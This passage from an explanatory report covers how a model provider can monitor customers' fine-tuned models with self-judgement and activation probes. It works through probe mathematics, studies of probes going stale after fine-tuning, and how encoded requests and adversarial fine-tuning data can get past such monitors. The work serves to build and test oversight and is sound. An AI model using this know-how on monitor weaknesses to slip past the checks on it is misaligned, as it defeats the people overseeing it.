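Encoded text is a more basic problem, because neither a general model nor a trained classifier has the customer's code. In the CIFR experiments, the general judge had instructions to watch for ciphers, along with examples. It did well on encodings that look scrambled and worst on those that look like ordinary writing, as the information argument predicts.

### Asking the fine-tuned model to judge itself

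The customer's own model is the only one sure to have learned the code, so the provider can send it the request again with instructions to assess whether the request is harmful. This self-judgement doesn't require the provider to identify the code or build anything for each customer. In the CIFR experiments, it did better than the general judge on ordinary-looking encodings, though it still made errors.

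The weakness of self-judgement is that the customer's data has shaped the model doing the judging. The CIFR paper warns that an adversary can choose a dataset that makes the model's judgements unreliable. The attacks in the benchmark were not designed to do this, so the self-judgement results come from fairly favourable conditions.

An honest customer's fine-tuning could also accidentally make the model worse at judging danger. The insurer, for example, trained its model to discuss claims, not to assess danger. Testing the model's judgement in plain English would reveal some of this damage, but the provider can't write test questions in a code it doesn't know.

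## How does an activation probe work, and how well does it do on ordinary text?

An activation probe also uses the customer's own model, but it works from the model's activations rather than its answer to a question.

### From activations to a score

Let h be the list of activations for one token at one layer. A linear probe has a list of the same length, w, and one extra number, b. It multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w, adds up the products and adds b:

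z = w·h + b

Real lists have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the method. Suppose w = (1.2, −0.5, 0.8), b = −1.0 and the model has computed h = (2, 1, 0.5). Then

z = (1.2 × 2) + (−0.5 × 1) + (0.8 × 0.5) − 1.0 = 1.3

Where w has a positive entry, a larger activation raises the score. Where the entry is negative, a larger activation lowers it. Since z can be any number, the probe converts it to a value between 0 and 1:

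p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.3)) ≈ 0.79

The provider can set one threshold for review and a higher one for refusal. If it reviews requests scoring above 0.6 and refuses those above 0.95, this request goes to a slower, more accurate classifier, and the insurer's chatbot answers unless that classifier flags it.

A p of 0.79 corresponds to odds of about 3.7 to 1 that a request is harmful, but those odds depend on the mix of examples in training, so p isn't the chance of harm in real traffic. If half the training examples were harmful and only one real request in a thousand is, the same evidence gives odds of 3.7 to 999, a probability of less than 0.4%. Providers can avoid this problem by setting thresholds based on measured false alarms.

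### How the probe learns w and b

To train a probe, the provider collects examples labelled harmful (y = 1) or harmless (y = 0), runs them through the model and saves the activations. Training then adjusts w and b to reduce the loss, which measures how far p is from the label:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

In the example above, the loss is 0.24 if the request is harmful and 1.54 if it is harmless. Each training step subtracts η(p − y)h from w and η(p − y) from b, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the request was harmless and η is 0.1, one step changes w to about (1.04, −0.58, 0.76) and b to about −1.08. The same request then gets z = 0.81 and p = 0.69, which is still too high but closer to 0. Training the probe takes many such steps over many examples, while the language model's weights stay fixed.

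The amount of training data varies widely. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, 2025). Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests on 3,175 examples (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026).

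Synthetic data can be good enough for training probes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to detect situations where a mistake could seriously harm the user. The probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91 on real-world datasets, performing about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors.

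A probe's training labels can come from another monitor. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* trained a probe using a text classifier's scores as labels, and it performed about as well as one trained on yes-or-no labels. A probe trained this way may also learn the classifier's mistakes.

A probe doesn't have to be linear, but in at least one comparison, a nonlinear probe scored only slightly higher than a linear one. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield et al., 2025) tested probes on WildGuard, a public set of harmful and harmless prompts. A linear probe with 5,377 parameters scored 86.9, and a small neural network with 257 times as many parameters scored 88.2.

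### Which activations to use

The provider has to choose which layers the probe reads. Kramár and colleagues used one layer, halfway through the model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in early experiments that the quality of their probes stayed high up to the final layer. A probe can also use every layer at once, by joining the layers' lists end to end and learning a longer w. This worked best in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, where about 1.4% of recorded attacks got past a probe that used all layers, and more got past probes that used fewer.

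Within each layer, the provider can choose among several sets of numbers. A layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's numbers separately. The layer adds both outputs to the list it received:

new h = old h + attention output + MLP output

This running total is the residual stream, and most earlier work on probes used it. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that probes on the MLP or attention outputs usually did better. They tested three openly available models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. On conversations about chemical weapons, probes on the MLP outputs beat probes on the residual stream by 6.6 to 12 percentage points on a measure that emphasises low false-positive rates. On biological weapons, the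 gains were smaller, at 1.5 to 3.6 points, and the best choice was the attention outputs for Llama and Gemma and the MLP outputs for Qwen.

This may be because the residual stream adds the two outputs together. A linear probe with access to every layer can recover that sum by subtracting one layer's total from the next, but it can't separate the two outputs. He et al. chose the type of activation for each subject by its measured performance, so a provider that had to choose in advance might do somewhat worse.

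The provider must also decide which tokens to score. The CIFR probe uses only the last one in the prompt. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared three other approaches on prompts about biological weapons:

| Method | How it works | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages the activations of all tokens, then scores the average | Worse than a text classifier that needs 0.6% of the main model's computation |
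| Moving average | Scores every token, smooths the scores and keeps the highest | Between text classifiers that need 2% and 9% |
| Added question | Appends a question about whether the prompt is dangerous, then scores the last token | Similar to the moving average |

The mean did badly on long prompts because a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average. The added question makes the model gather the relevant information in one place, but the model has to process extra text for every prompt. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) recommends this prompted probe when the provider has enough computing power, because it needs less training data and performs well on new kinds of input. With enough training data, probes can also do much better than asking the model for its verdict.

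### Scoring a response while the model writes it

A monitor that can stop a response partway through has to score it token by token, but training labels usually cover a whole exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the example of two exchanges that share a harmless opening, but only one later turns harmful. If training applies each exchange's label to all its tokens, the opening is labelled harmful in one case and harmless in the other. Training then pushes the harmless opening's score towards 0.5.

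The team solved this by giving each position in the text a weight proportional to e^z, so that positions with low scores barely count in training. The probe can then score the opening low without much penalty. But this puts most of the weight on a few high-scoring passages, and He and colleagues found that the probe learned to rely on sensitive words. For example, it flagged a novelist who wanted a name for a fictional disease and had suggested "Neo-Ebola". He and colleagues kept the earlier method's sliding average but changed how training uses the result.

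The sliding average corrects for stray high scores on single tokens. At each token t, the probe averages the latest 16 scores:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token in a passage scores 8 and the other fifteen score −1, the average is −0.44, which is below the midpoint between harmful and harmless. A passage in which most tokens score high still gets a high average.

Each such average covers a window of 16 tokens. To keep one or two windows from determining the result, He and colleagues score each training example as the average of its K highest-scoring windows, with K = 8. Suppose a harmless conversation has ten separate windows, one that scores 4 because of the word "Ebola" and nine that score −2. The earlier method would put 98% of the weight on the "Ebola" window. The average of the eight highest windows is −1.25, which gives p = 0.22, so the conversation can still score low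 despite that one word. K = 4 and K = 16 both did worse in their tests.

In practice, a new window ends at every token, so neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. One extreme token could raise the scores of all eight of the highest-scoring windows. The method therefore requires less independent evidence than the example suggests.

The team added a variance penalty to training to discourage sharp jumps at technical terms. It measures how unevenly the high scores are spread:

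penalty = Σ qₜ(z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σ qₜ

Here qₜ is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows with the window's score, and μ is the average score under those weights. Training adds 1% of this penalty to the loss, but only for harmless examples. In harmful exchanges the score can legitimately jump, for instance when a dangerous request comes early and the details follow much later. Applying the penalty to harmful examples too lowered performance slightly.

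These changes apply to training. When the probe is in use, a running average smooths its scores, combining 10% of the newest score with 90% of the previous average. This keeps brief fluctuations from triggering an alarm and lets evidence build up across tokens, but it also delays detection. If the average is −2 and the model starts writing text that scores a steady 4, the average takes 11 tokens to pass 2. The team tried giving the newest score 30%, 50% and 70% of the weight so that the average would react faster, but detection got worse each time.

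Stricter thresholds also lengthen the delay. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) compares three detectors that score responses as a model writes them. Their median delays were 5 to 7 tokens when they were allowed to flag 5% of harmless responses, and 8 to 17 tokens when they were allowed to flag only 1%.

### Results on unencoded text

He et al. mainly report log-space AUROC, the average true-positive rate over false-positive rates spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%. Random scoring would get about 2% on this metric, compared with 50% on ordinary AUROC.

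For biological weapons, the tests used about 7,000 harmful exchanges from Anthropic's red-teaming, 11,000 harmless WildChat conversations, and a separate collection of harmful and harmless conversations about biology. The chemical tests combined red-teaming attacks with harmless science questions from exams and public datasets. The general tests used the data from McKenzie and colleagues, in which a "high-stakes" conversation is often about health, law or money and need not be malicious. These are the results for probes on Llama 3.1 8B, with the averages in the last column calculated from the individual datasets:

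| Training method | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | General high-stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 82.2% | 81.7% | 66.5% |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | 65.4% | 78.9% | 65.9% |
| Kramár and colleagues | 56.5% | 70.1% | 62.8% |

On biological weapons, the new method gains a large 16.8 points over the earlier Anthropic method. Averaging the highest windows accounts for 13.5 of those points, and the variance penalty accounts for the rest. Ordinary AUROC rises only from 97.4% to 98.2%, because most of its range covers false-positive rates that no provider would accept. On chemical weapons, the lead is less certain for Llama because it is about the size of the standard deviation reported for the new method. The lead for Qwen is similar in size, but the results varied much less.

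The probes did much worse on the biology conversations than on the mix of attacks and everyday chat. On Llama, the new probe scored 96% on the mix and 68% on the biology conversations. The team's rebuilt version of the probe from Kramár and colleagues scored 93% and 20%. It could distinguish weapons requests from everyday chat but not reliably from legitimate biology. This weakness would mostly affect customers who work in biology.

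In the general tests, the new method did worse than simpler ones. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, averaged 69.7% on Llama, and the pattern was the same on the other two models. Even a plain average over all tokens did better than the new method on all three models. But these simpler probes need the complete text, so they can't stop a response partway through. He and colleagues suggest that the general conversations, at about 300 tokens compared with 3,000 in the weapons tests, were too short for a method that looks for sustained evidence. They also point out that the definition of "high-stakes" was vague.

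The team also used LoRA to fine-tune a language model as a text classifier that answers yes or no. On Llama, the probe scored roughly the same as the classifier on biological weapons (82.2% vs. 82.4%) and clearly lower on general high-stakes conversations (66.5% vs. 74.0%). On chemical weapons, the probe scored higher (76.3% vs. 66.4%), though these figures don't match the Llama result in the table and seem to come from another model. The classifier's adapter had about 90 million parameters, while the probe had 262,000. So the probe is competitive on narrow, carefully defined dangers, but the classifier does better when the category is broad.

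Probes on larger models may do better. The chemical score rose from 76.2% on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 79.0% on the 14-billion version and 80.5% on the 32-billion version. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 against about 7,000 recorded attacks. The probe almost matched a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 when both refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did, and the attackers had not been trying to get past it.

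### Inputs unlike the training data

A probe can also fail when its inputs differ from its training data in an ordinary way, such as length. Kramár and colleagues found this when they trained probes on short requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on prompts that contained the same kind of request among large amounts of code. The harmless prompts in this test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

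| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single tokens only | 9.5% | 0% | 82.1% |

The plain average fails because harmless tokens can far outnumber the tokens of an attack. If 100 tokens of an attack score 5 and the remaining 899,900 tokens score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. An attention probe can give the attack more weight, but its weights must still add up to 1 over the whole prompt, so hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can together outweigh the attack.

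The fix was to compute the weighted average within windows of 10 tokens and use the highest average as the score. Harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't lower that score. A longer prompt has more harmless windows that could score high by accident, but averaging within windows kept false alarms down. The last row of the table shows how severe the problem can be when a probe relies on single tokens instead.

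Training on long prompts worked as well, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. It also prepares a probe only for differences that the provider has thought of. The window method generalised to long prompts without any in its training data, although the team developed it knowing that probes could fail on long prompts.

The window probe did worse in other tests. It missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a text classifier, missed 14% and 21% respectively. All these tests covered only requests, not responses. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini products, and Kramár and colleagues advise both choosing a suitable probe design and training on varied data.

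A provider would face similar differences between customers' inputs. The insurer's policyholders may send two-line questions, while a software company may submit whole code repositories. Fine-tuning can also change the activations a model produces for the same input.

### Harmful meaning or suspicious wording?

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes mostly learn surface patterns. They trained probes to separate one public set of harmful prompts from one set of everyday instructions. Accuracy was usually above 98% on new prompts from the same sets, but fell sharply on harmful prompts from other sets. In one case, the accuracy of a probe on Llama 3.1 70B fell from 99.4% to 0.5%, so it labelled almost every harmful prompt harmless.

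They then replaced the harmful parts of prompts but kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B still flagged about 79% of the altered prompts from one dataset. When they rephrased the same harmless content, the probe flagged only 4%. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original data, with most accuracies above 95%.

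These results show that a probe can learn to detect a dataset's style instead of harm. They are weaker evidence against probes trained on harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones, because the probes tested had no such examples. The near-zero accuracies could also come partly from a threshold set too high, since a probe can score harmful prompts above harmless ones and still put both below the threshold.

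Later experiments suggest that probes detect more than the words in a prompt, but that they also respond to things other than harm. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. Probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best word-based classifier reached 0.73. At their default threshold, the same probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous in another dataset.

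He and colleagues trained a probe only on English conversations. Its AUROC was 99.9% on English conversations and 99.7% on conversations in other languages. A probe that had learned only English phrasing should have done much worse in the other languages. But names of pathogens and chemicals are often similar across languages, so the probe may still rely partly on vocabulary.

### Do probes and text classifiers make the same mistakes?

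The 2024 paper *Activation Monitoring* gave an early reason to use both kinds of monitor. It reported no correlation between the errors of probes and those of text classifiers. If that held generally, each monitor would catch many of the cases the other missed.

Later work found a weaker version of this. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a probe to decide which prompts a large text classifier should examine. The combination sometimes did slightly better than the classifier alone. They attributed this to uncorrelated errors, because the probe screened out more of the classifier's false alarms than of its correct detections. *Constitutional Classifiers++* measured the correlation directly on recorded attacks. The probe's scores were correlated with a text classifier's, but less strongly than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's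 stopped more attacks than either alone or a pair of text classifiers. The paper tuned the weights of the two scores on its test data, but equal weights worked almost as well, so the tuning probably explains little of the gain.

Probes and text classifiers make some of the same mistakes. He and colleagues wrote 448 plainly harmless prompts based on 64 terms associated with biological weapons, including crossword clues, spelling corrections and questions about where a word comes from. All the probes did worse on these prompts than in the main biological tests, and the fine-tuned text classifier's performance fell by a similar amount.

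## Does a probe still work after a customer's ordinary fine-tuning?

A provider's simplest option is to train one probe on the base model and apply it unchanged to every customer's model. The input to this frozen probe then comes from a model that fine-tuning has changed. If the probe's accuracy falls as a result, the probe has gone stale.

### How fine-tuning can mislead a probe

The example probe in the previous section had w = (1.2, −0.5, 0.8) and b = −1.0. It gave a request with activations h = (2, 1, 0.5) a probability of 0.79, which was enough to send the request for review. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes the model and someone then sends the same request. The model now computes h = (1.0, 1.5, 0.5), so

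z = (1.2 × 1.0) − (0.5 × 1.5) + (0.8 × 0.5) − 1.0 = −0.15

and p ≈ 0.46. The threshold for review is 0.6, so the request passes. It is as harmful as before, but the model now represents it differently.

The provider can correct for this by running a set of prompts through both models, averaging the change in activations, and subtracting that average from the new activations. If the average shift is (−1.0, 0.5, 0), the result is (2, 1, 0.5) again, and p returns to 0.79. The shift varies from prompt to prompt, so the correction will usually be approximate. With an average shift of (−0.8, 0.4, 0), the corrected p would be 0.73, still high enough for a review.

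The size of a shift is a poor guide to how much it harms the probe, because only movement along w changes the probe's score. A shift of (0.5, 1.2, 0) is larger than the one above, but it changes the score by (1.2 × 0.5) − (0.5 × 1.2) = 0.

Subtraction also can't fix every kind of change. Suppose harmful and harmless requests used to differ mainly in the first entry of h, but after fine-tuning they differ mainly in an entry the probe gives little weight. The probe now gives them similar scores, and subtracting the same numbers from both sets of activations doesn't change the gap between those scores. The provider would need to retrain the probe or convert the new activations back into the old arrangement.

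### How often frozen probes went stale

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested four kinds of frozen probe on two openly available models, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. One kind detected harmful prompts, another personal data and a third high-stakes situations. The fourth, the refusal probe, separated prompts that a model should refuse from harmless prompts that sound similar. All were linear probes on the last token of the prompt.

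Duan applied twelve kinds of update to the models. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Three were LoRA adapters, one each for following general instructions, refusing harmful requests and removing personal data from text. Another three merged those adapters into the base weights. The last was a QLoRA adapter, trained on top of a quantized model to refuse harmful requests.

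Duan tested each probe at six layers and trained five versions on different subsets of the data. Each combination of model, purpose, update, layer and version is a cell. Three of the quantized versions did not exist for Gemma, which left 2,520 cells. Duan fixed two measures of damage before the full run:

- A big drop is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 from the base model to the updated one.
- An operational failure is an AUROC below 0.70 after the update, whatever it was before.

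Only probes with an AUROC of at least 0.75 on the base model counted, and all of them met that standard.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all five forms | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the form | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

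Quantization is meant to preserve a model's behaviour, while fine-tuning is meant to change it, which may explain the contrast. Merging the adapters made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in weights, not from how the provider serves the adapter. The contrast also held for cut-offs for a big drop from 0.03 to 0.07, with the rate of big drops staying below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning.

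The four purposes differed widely:

| Purpose of the probe | Median AUROC on the base model | Big drops | Operational failures | Median loss of TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.85 | 57.1% | 28.4% | 6.7 points |
| Harmful prompts | 0.95 | 35.9% | 4.3% | 10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21.0% | 4.0% | 11.7 points |
| Refusal | 0.99 | 7.9% | 0% | 3.3 points |

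These rates include the quantized models, which account for a third of the cells but only about 16 of the 768 big drops. For fine-tuned models alone, Duan's counts imply that at least half of the harmful-prompt cells had a big drop and about 6% failed operationally. For personal data, more than four-fifths had a big drop and 43% failed operationally. The personal-data probes started with the lowest AUROC, and one of the three adapters retrained the behaviour those probes monitor. Duan also suggests that fine-tuning may displace a narrow detail, such as whether a text contains a phone number, more easily than a broad idea like harm.

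The TPR losses show that a small fall in AUROC can hide a larger loss at the thresholds a provider would use. The TPR figures are rough, though, because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, and one or two of those determine the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate.

The study is also narrower than its number of cells suggests. The 1,680 cells for fine-tuned models seem to come from only eight trained adapters, which Duan reused across purposes, layers and versions of the probe. Retraining the refusal adapter with different random seeds gave similar results, but a provider's customers train models for far more than three purposes. The study is a single-author preprint, both models are small, and none of the training was hostile.

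### Does fine-tuning erase the signal or move it?

Duan retrained probes on the activations of updated models in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the AUROC that the frozen probes had lost. Retraining could do this only because the updated models' activations still differed between, say, harmful and harmless prompts.

Research on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large dictionary of features, has found something similar. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. *Feature Drift*, by Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, compared base models with their chat versions and concluded that fine-tuning mostly repurposes existing features, which remain relevant but become active in different contexts or with different strengths. A frozen probe could therefore give wrong results even when the features it relies on are still present, because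 their activation levels may no longer mean the same thing.

Transfer is not always this good. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* describes work by Kissane and colleagues (2024), who applied base-model dictionaries to chat models. For Mistral 7B, the base dictionary preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting text, almost as much as a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. But for an early 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the base dictionary reconstructed the activations poorly.

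Retraining the probe doesn't always recover the full loss either. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe retrained at each stage fell to 0.792, so retraining recovered only about half the loss. The probe was not designed to detect harm, and customers' supervised fine-tuning is a different kind of training, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a signal survives fine-tuning.

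### Realignment without labels

Retraining normally requires labelled examples. Duan also tested realignment, which adapts the activations to the old probe and needs no labels.

The process starts with a set of unlabelled prompts that are not in the test set. Duan ran each prompt through the base model and the fine-tuned model, and saved a pair of activations from the same layer, h from the base model and h′ from the fine-tuned one. The next step is to fit a matrix A that makes Ah′ as close as possible to h across all the pairs. Duan doesn't specify the fitting method, but a common choice is to minimise

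Σ ‖Ah′ − h‖²

with a penalty that keeps the numbers in A small. When the fine-tuned model is in use, the monitor multiplies each new h′ by A and gives the result to the frozen probe, which computes w·(Ah′) + b. Each entry of Ah′ can combine many entries of h′, so the matrix can bring back a signal that has moved from one set of entries to another.

Duan tested this on 216 cells and counted a cell as repaired if realignment recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70. In 105 cells the probe wasn't stale enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The standard is lenient, but realignment typically returned AUROC to about the base model's level. For personal data, AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the base model. For harmful prompts, it returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951.

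As a check, Duan fitted the matrix to mismatched pairs, with h and h′ from different prompts, and also tried random rotations. Both made the probes much worse. The repair therefore depends on matching the two models' activations for the same text, as expected if fine-tuning has moved the signal.

Realignment was less reliable in a concurrent study of two models. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) followed probes through several stages of training and found that label-free realignment closed much of the gap to a retrained probe. However, the realigned probe sometimes still fell short of the retrained one, and in some cases it did worse than the original frozen probe.

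### Why other studies found larger and smaller losses

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, followed Duan's approach with the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They trained probes on XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, and then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. Fine-tuning lowered the AUROC of standard probes by about 0.05 to 0.10 on average, while quantization lowered it by less than 0.04. These results support Duan's contrast between fine-tuning and quantization, but not Duan's finding that refusal probes are stable. Duan's refusal probe, which also used XSTest, had a big drop in at most 12% of cells even on fine-tuned models.

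Other frozen probes performed about as well after fine-tuning as before. The study of distilled models trained probes on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, a chat version and a version fine-tuned on another model's written reasoning. On XSTest, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC, perhaps because some of the movement was at right angles to w.

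Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B with LoRA on three datasets, with three training lengths for each. Their probes' AUROC fell by a median of about 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's LoRA cells. None of the nine runs met Duan's criteria for a stale probe.

A probe can keep some of its accuracy even after fine-tuning on a few harmful examples has damaged a model's safeguards. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), frozen probes on such models had AUROCs of 0.824 to 0.942. The lowest was barely above the 0.813 of a classifier that used only the words in the prompt.

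Shire and Kim say they can't explain why their losses were smaller than Duan's, because the studies used different models, data, tasks and amounts of training. The choice of tokens may also matter. Duan's probes used only the last token of the prompt, whereas Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens. When they switched some of their tests on released models to the last token, AUROC changed by almost 0.05 in one case, compared with at most 0.006 in their main tests, which used averaging. Because the switch also led them to choose layers again, they couldn't tell which change was responsible.

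### False alarms can rise while AUROC stays the same

AUROC depends only on whether harmful requests score above harmless ones. If fine-tuning raises every score by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, but more harmless requests cross a fixed threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless requests are normally distributed, and the provider sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so that the probe flags 1% of them. If fine-tuning raises all the scores by one standard deviation, the probe flags about 9% of harmless requests. If fine-tuning lowers them by the same amount, false alarms almost disappear, but the probe misses more harmful requests.

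Shire and Kim found this in real models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then tested the probe on a later version of the same model. In their most extreme case, the change from the original Mistral 7B to its chat version, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. Across 18 tests of released models, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one, where the true-positive rate also dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. Under Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes would have counted as stale.

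Most of the large changes occurred when a developer turned a raw text-prediction model into a chat model, which alters the model more than a typical customer's fine-tuning would. Nine of the tests covered smaller changes, either an update to a newer version of a chat model or a single stage of turning a raw model into a chat model. In three of those nine, the rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. In two of those three, the prompt format had changed along with the weights, so the new weights may not have been the only cause.

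The LoRA runs are closer to what a customer does. Training on Alpaca's everyday instructions left the false-positive rate off target by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6 at a typical layer. Training on two datasets about harmlessness and safety left it off by a factor of roughly 5 to 14. One of those datasets shared some examples with the test prompts, but the other didn't and gave similar results. A customer who trains a chatbot to be more cautious could therefore trigger more false alarms than one who trains it on routine questions. Longer training didn't make the errors worse, since the largest ones came after only 25 steps. But each figure comes from a single run, and all the runs started from the raw version of Mistral 7B.

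The study of distilled models also found that the false alarm rate can change even when AUROC stays stable. After distillation, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models.

A provider can correct the threshold without changing the probe. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and moved the threshold to the point where the probe flagged 1% of them. In nine tests on released models, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%. The method needs no labelled harmful examples, but it can't restore accuracy the probe has lost.

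The stored prompts need to resemble the harmless traffic the model will receive. If the provider sets the insurer's threshold using questions about cooking and homework, the probe could still flag too many ordinary questions about house fires.

This step is still necessary after realignment. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map on their nine LoRA runs. The false-positive rate remained off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine runs with one kind, and in three runs with the other, which allowed only rotations and reflections.

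### What a provider could do for each customer

| Option | Work for each new adapter | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frozen probe | None | Big drops in 43% of Duan's LoRA cells; little loss of AUROC in some other studies | The provider doesn't know which customers it fails for |
| Frozen probe with a new threshold | Run about 1,000 harmless prompts | False-positive rate back on target in Shire and Kim's tests of released models | Can't recover lost accuracy |
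| Realignment | Run unlabelled prompts and fit a matrix for each layer in use | All 111 stale cells repaired in Duan's test | Threshold still needs checking |
| Retraining | Run labelled prompts and train each probe again | Median recovery of 98% in Duan's test | Every probe needs retraining for every adapter |
| Anchored probe | None | Lost less AUROC than standard probes in Bakker and Louizos's test | One set of prompts; no test of the threshold after fine-tuning |
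| One probe trained on many fine-tuned models | None once the probe is trained | CIFR's probe uses this approach | May fail on a model unlike those in its training |

The anchored probe comes from Bakker and Louizos. It describes each prompt by how closely the model's activations resemble those for a few hundred reference prompts, called anchors. For each anchor, the monitor joins the activations from several layers into one long list and measures the angle between the prompt's list u and the anchor's list v:

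angle = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

The probe's input is the list of these angles. After the refusal training, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.033 to 0.042 on the 3-billion-parameter model and by 0.001 to 0.012 on the 7-billion-parameter model. Recomputing the anchors' activations after each update didn't reliably help, so the provider can keep using those from the base model. The method is promising for a provider with many customers, but tests with more varied fine-tuning and measurements at low false-positive rates would give better evidence.

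Realignment needs no labels, but this is of limited value to a provider, which already has the labelled prompts it used to train the original probe. Those labels still apply, because a harmful request is still harmful when a customer's model processes it, so the provider can run the same prompts through the new model and retrain the probe. Realignment is more useful when the provider has several probes at the same layer, because one matrix works for all of them. It also needn't slow the monitor down. Since w·(Ah′) equals (Aᵀw)·h′, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, the provider can compute the adjusted weights Aᵀw once and store them as a new probe.

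A sensible minimum would be to reset the threshold for every adapter, then use the stored labelled prompts to check how well the probe still separates harmful from harmless requests. The provider would realign or retrain the probe only where it had lost accuracy. Averages across customers would not be enough, because a probe that works for the insurer may fail for another customer.

A provider with a thousand adapters might want to know which probes to check first. Duan trained statistical models to predict how much AUROC a probe would lose, using facts available before testing the updated model, such as the kind of update, the layer and the distance between harmful and harmless activations in the base model. For updates left out of training, the predicted rankings had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.63 for the best table of past averages. When only 30% of the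 cells could be checked, using the predictions to choose them found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives Duan compared. But the predictions were only slightly better than the table of averages when the base model was new. Two base models are too few to learn how models differ.

Training one probe on many fine-tuned models could avoid most of this work. Training tends to give less weight to a signal whose location in the activations changes between adapters than to one whose location stays the same. The CIFR benchmark tested such a probe on encoded text. A provider can use ordinary prompts to realign or retrain a probe, but it has no examples of a code it doesn't know.

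## Can a probe detect harmful content that the text hides in a code?

To answer an encoded request usefully, a model has to work out what the request means. That meaning should appear in the model's activations even if it never appears in the text, so a probe might detect a harmful request written in a code that nobody at the provider can read.

The probe has an advantage over a text classifier because its input is the activations of a model that the customer has fine-tuned to use the code. Fine-tuning stores the key in the model's weights, and the model applies it to each encoded request. The provider can copy the resulting activations without knowing the key.

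If this hypothesis is right, the same text should get different scores in different models. Take the probe from the earlier examples, with w = (1.2, −0.5, 0.8) and b = −1.0, and suppose someone sends the harmful request in code. The base model can't read the code and computes h = (0.3, 0.8, 0.1), so

z = (1.2 × 0.3) − (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.1) − 1.0 = −0.96
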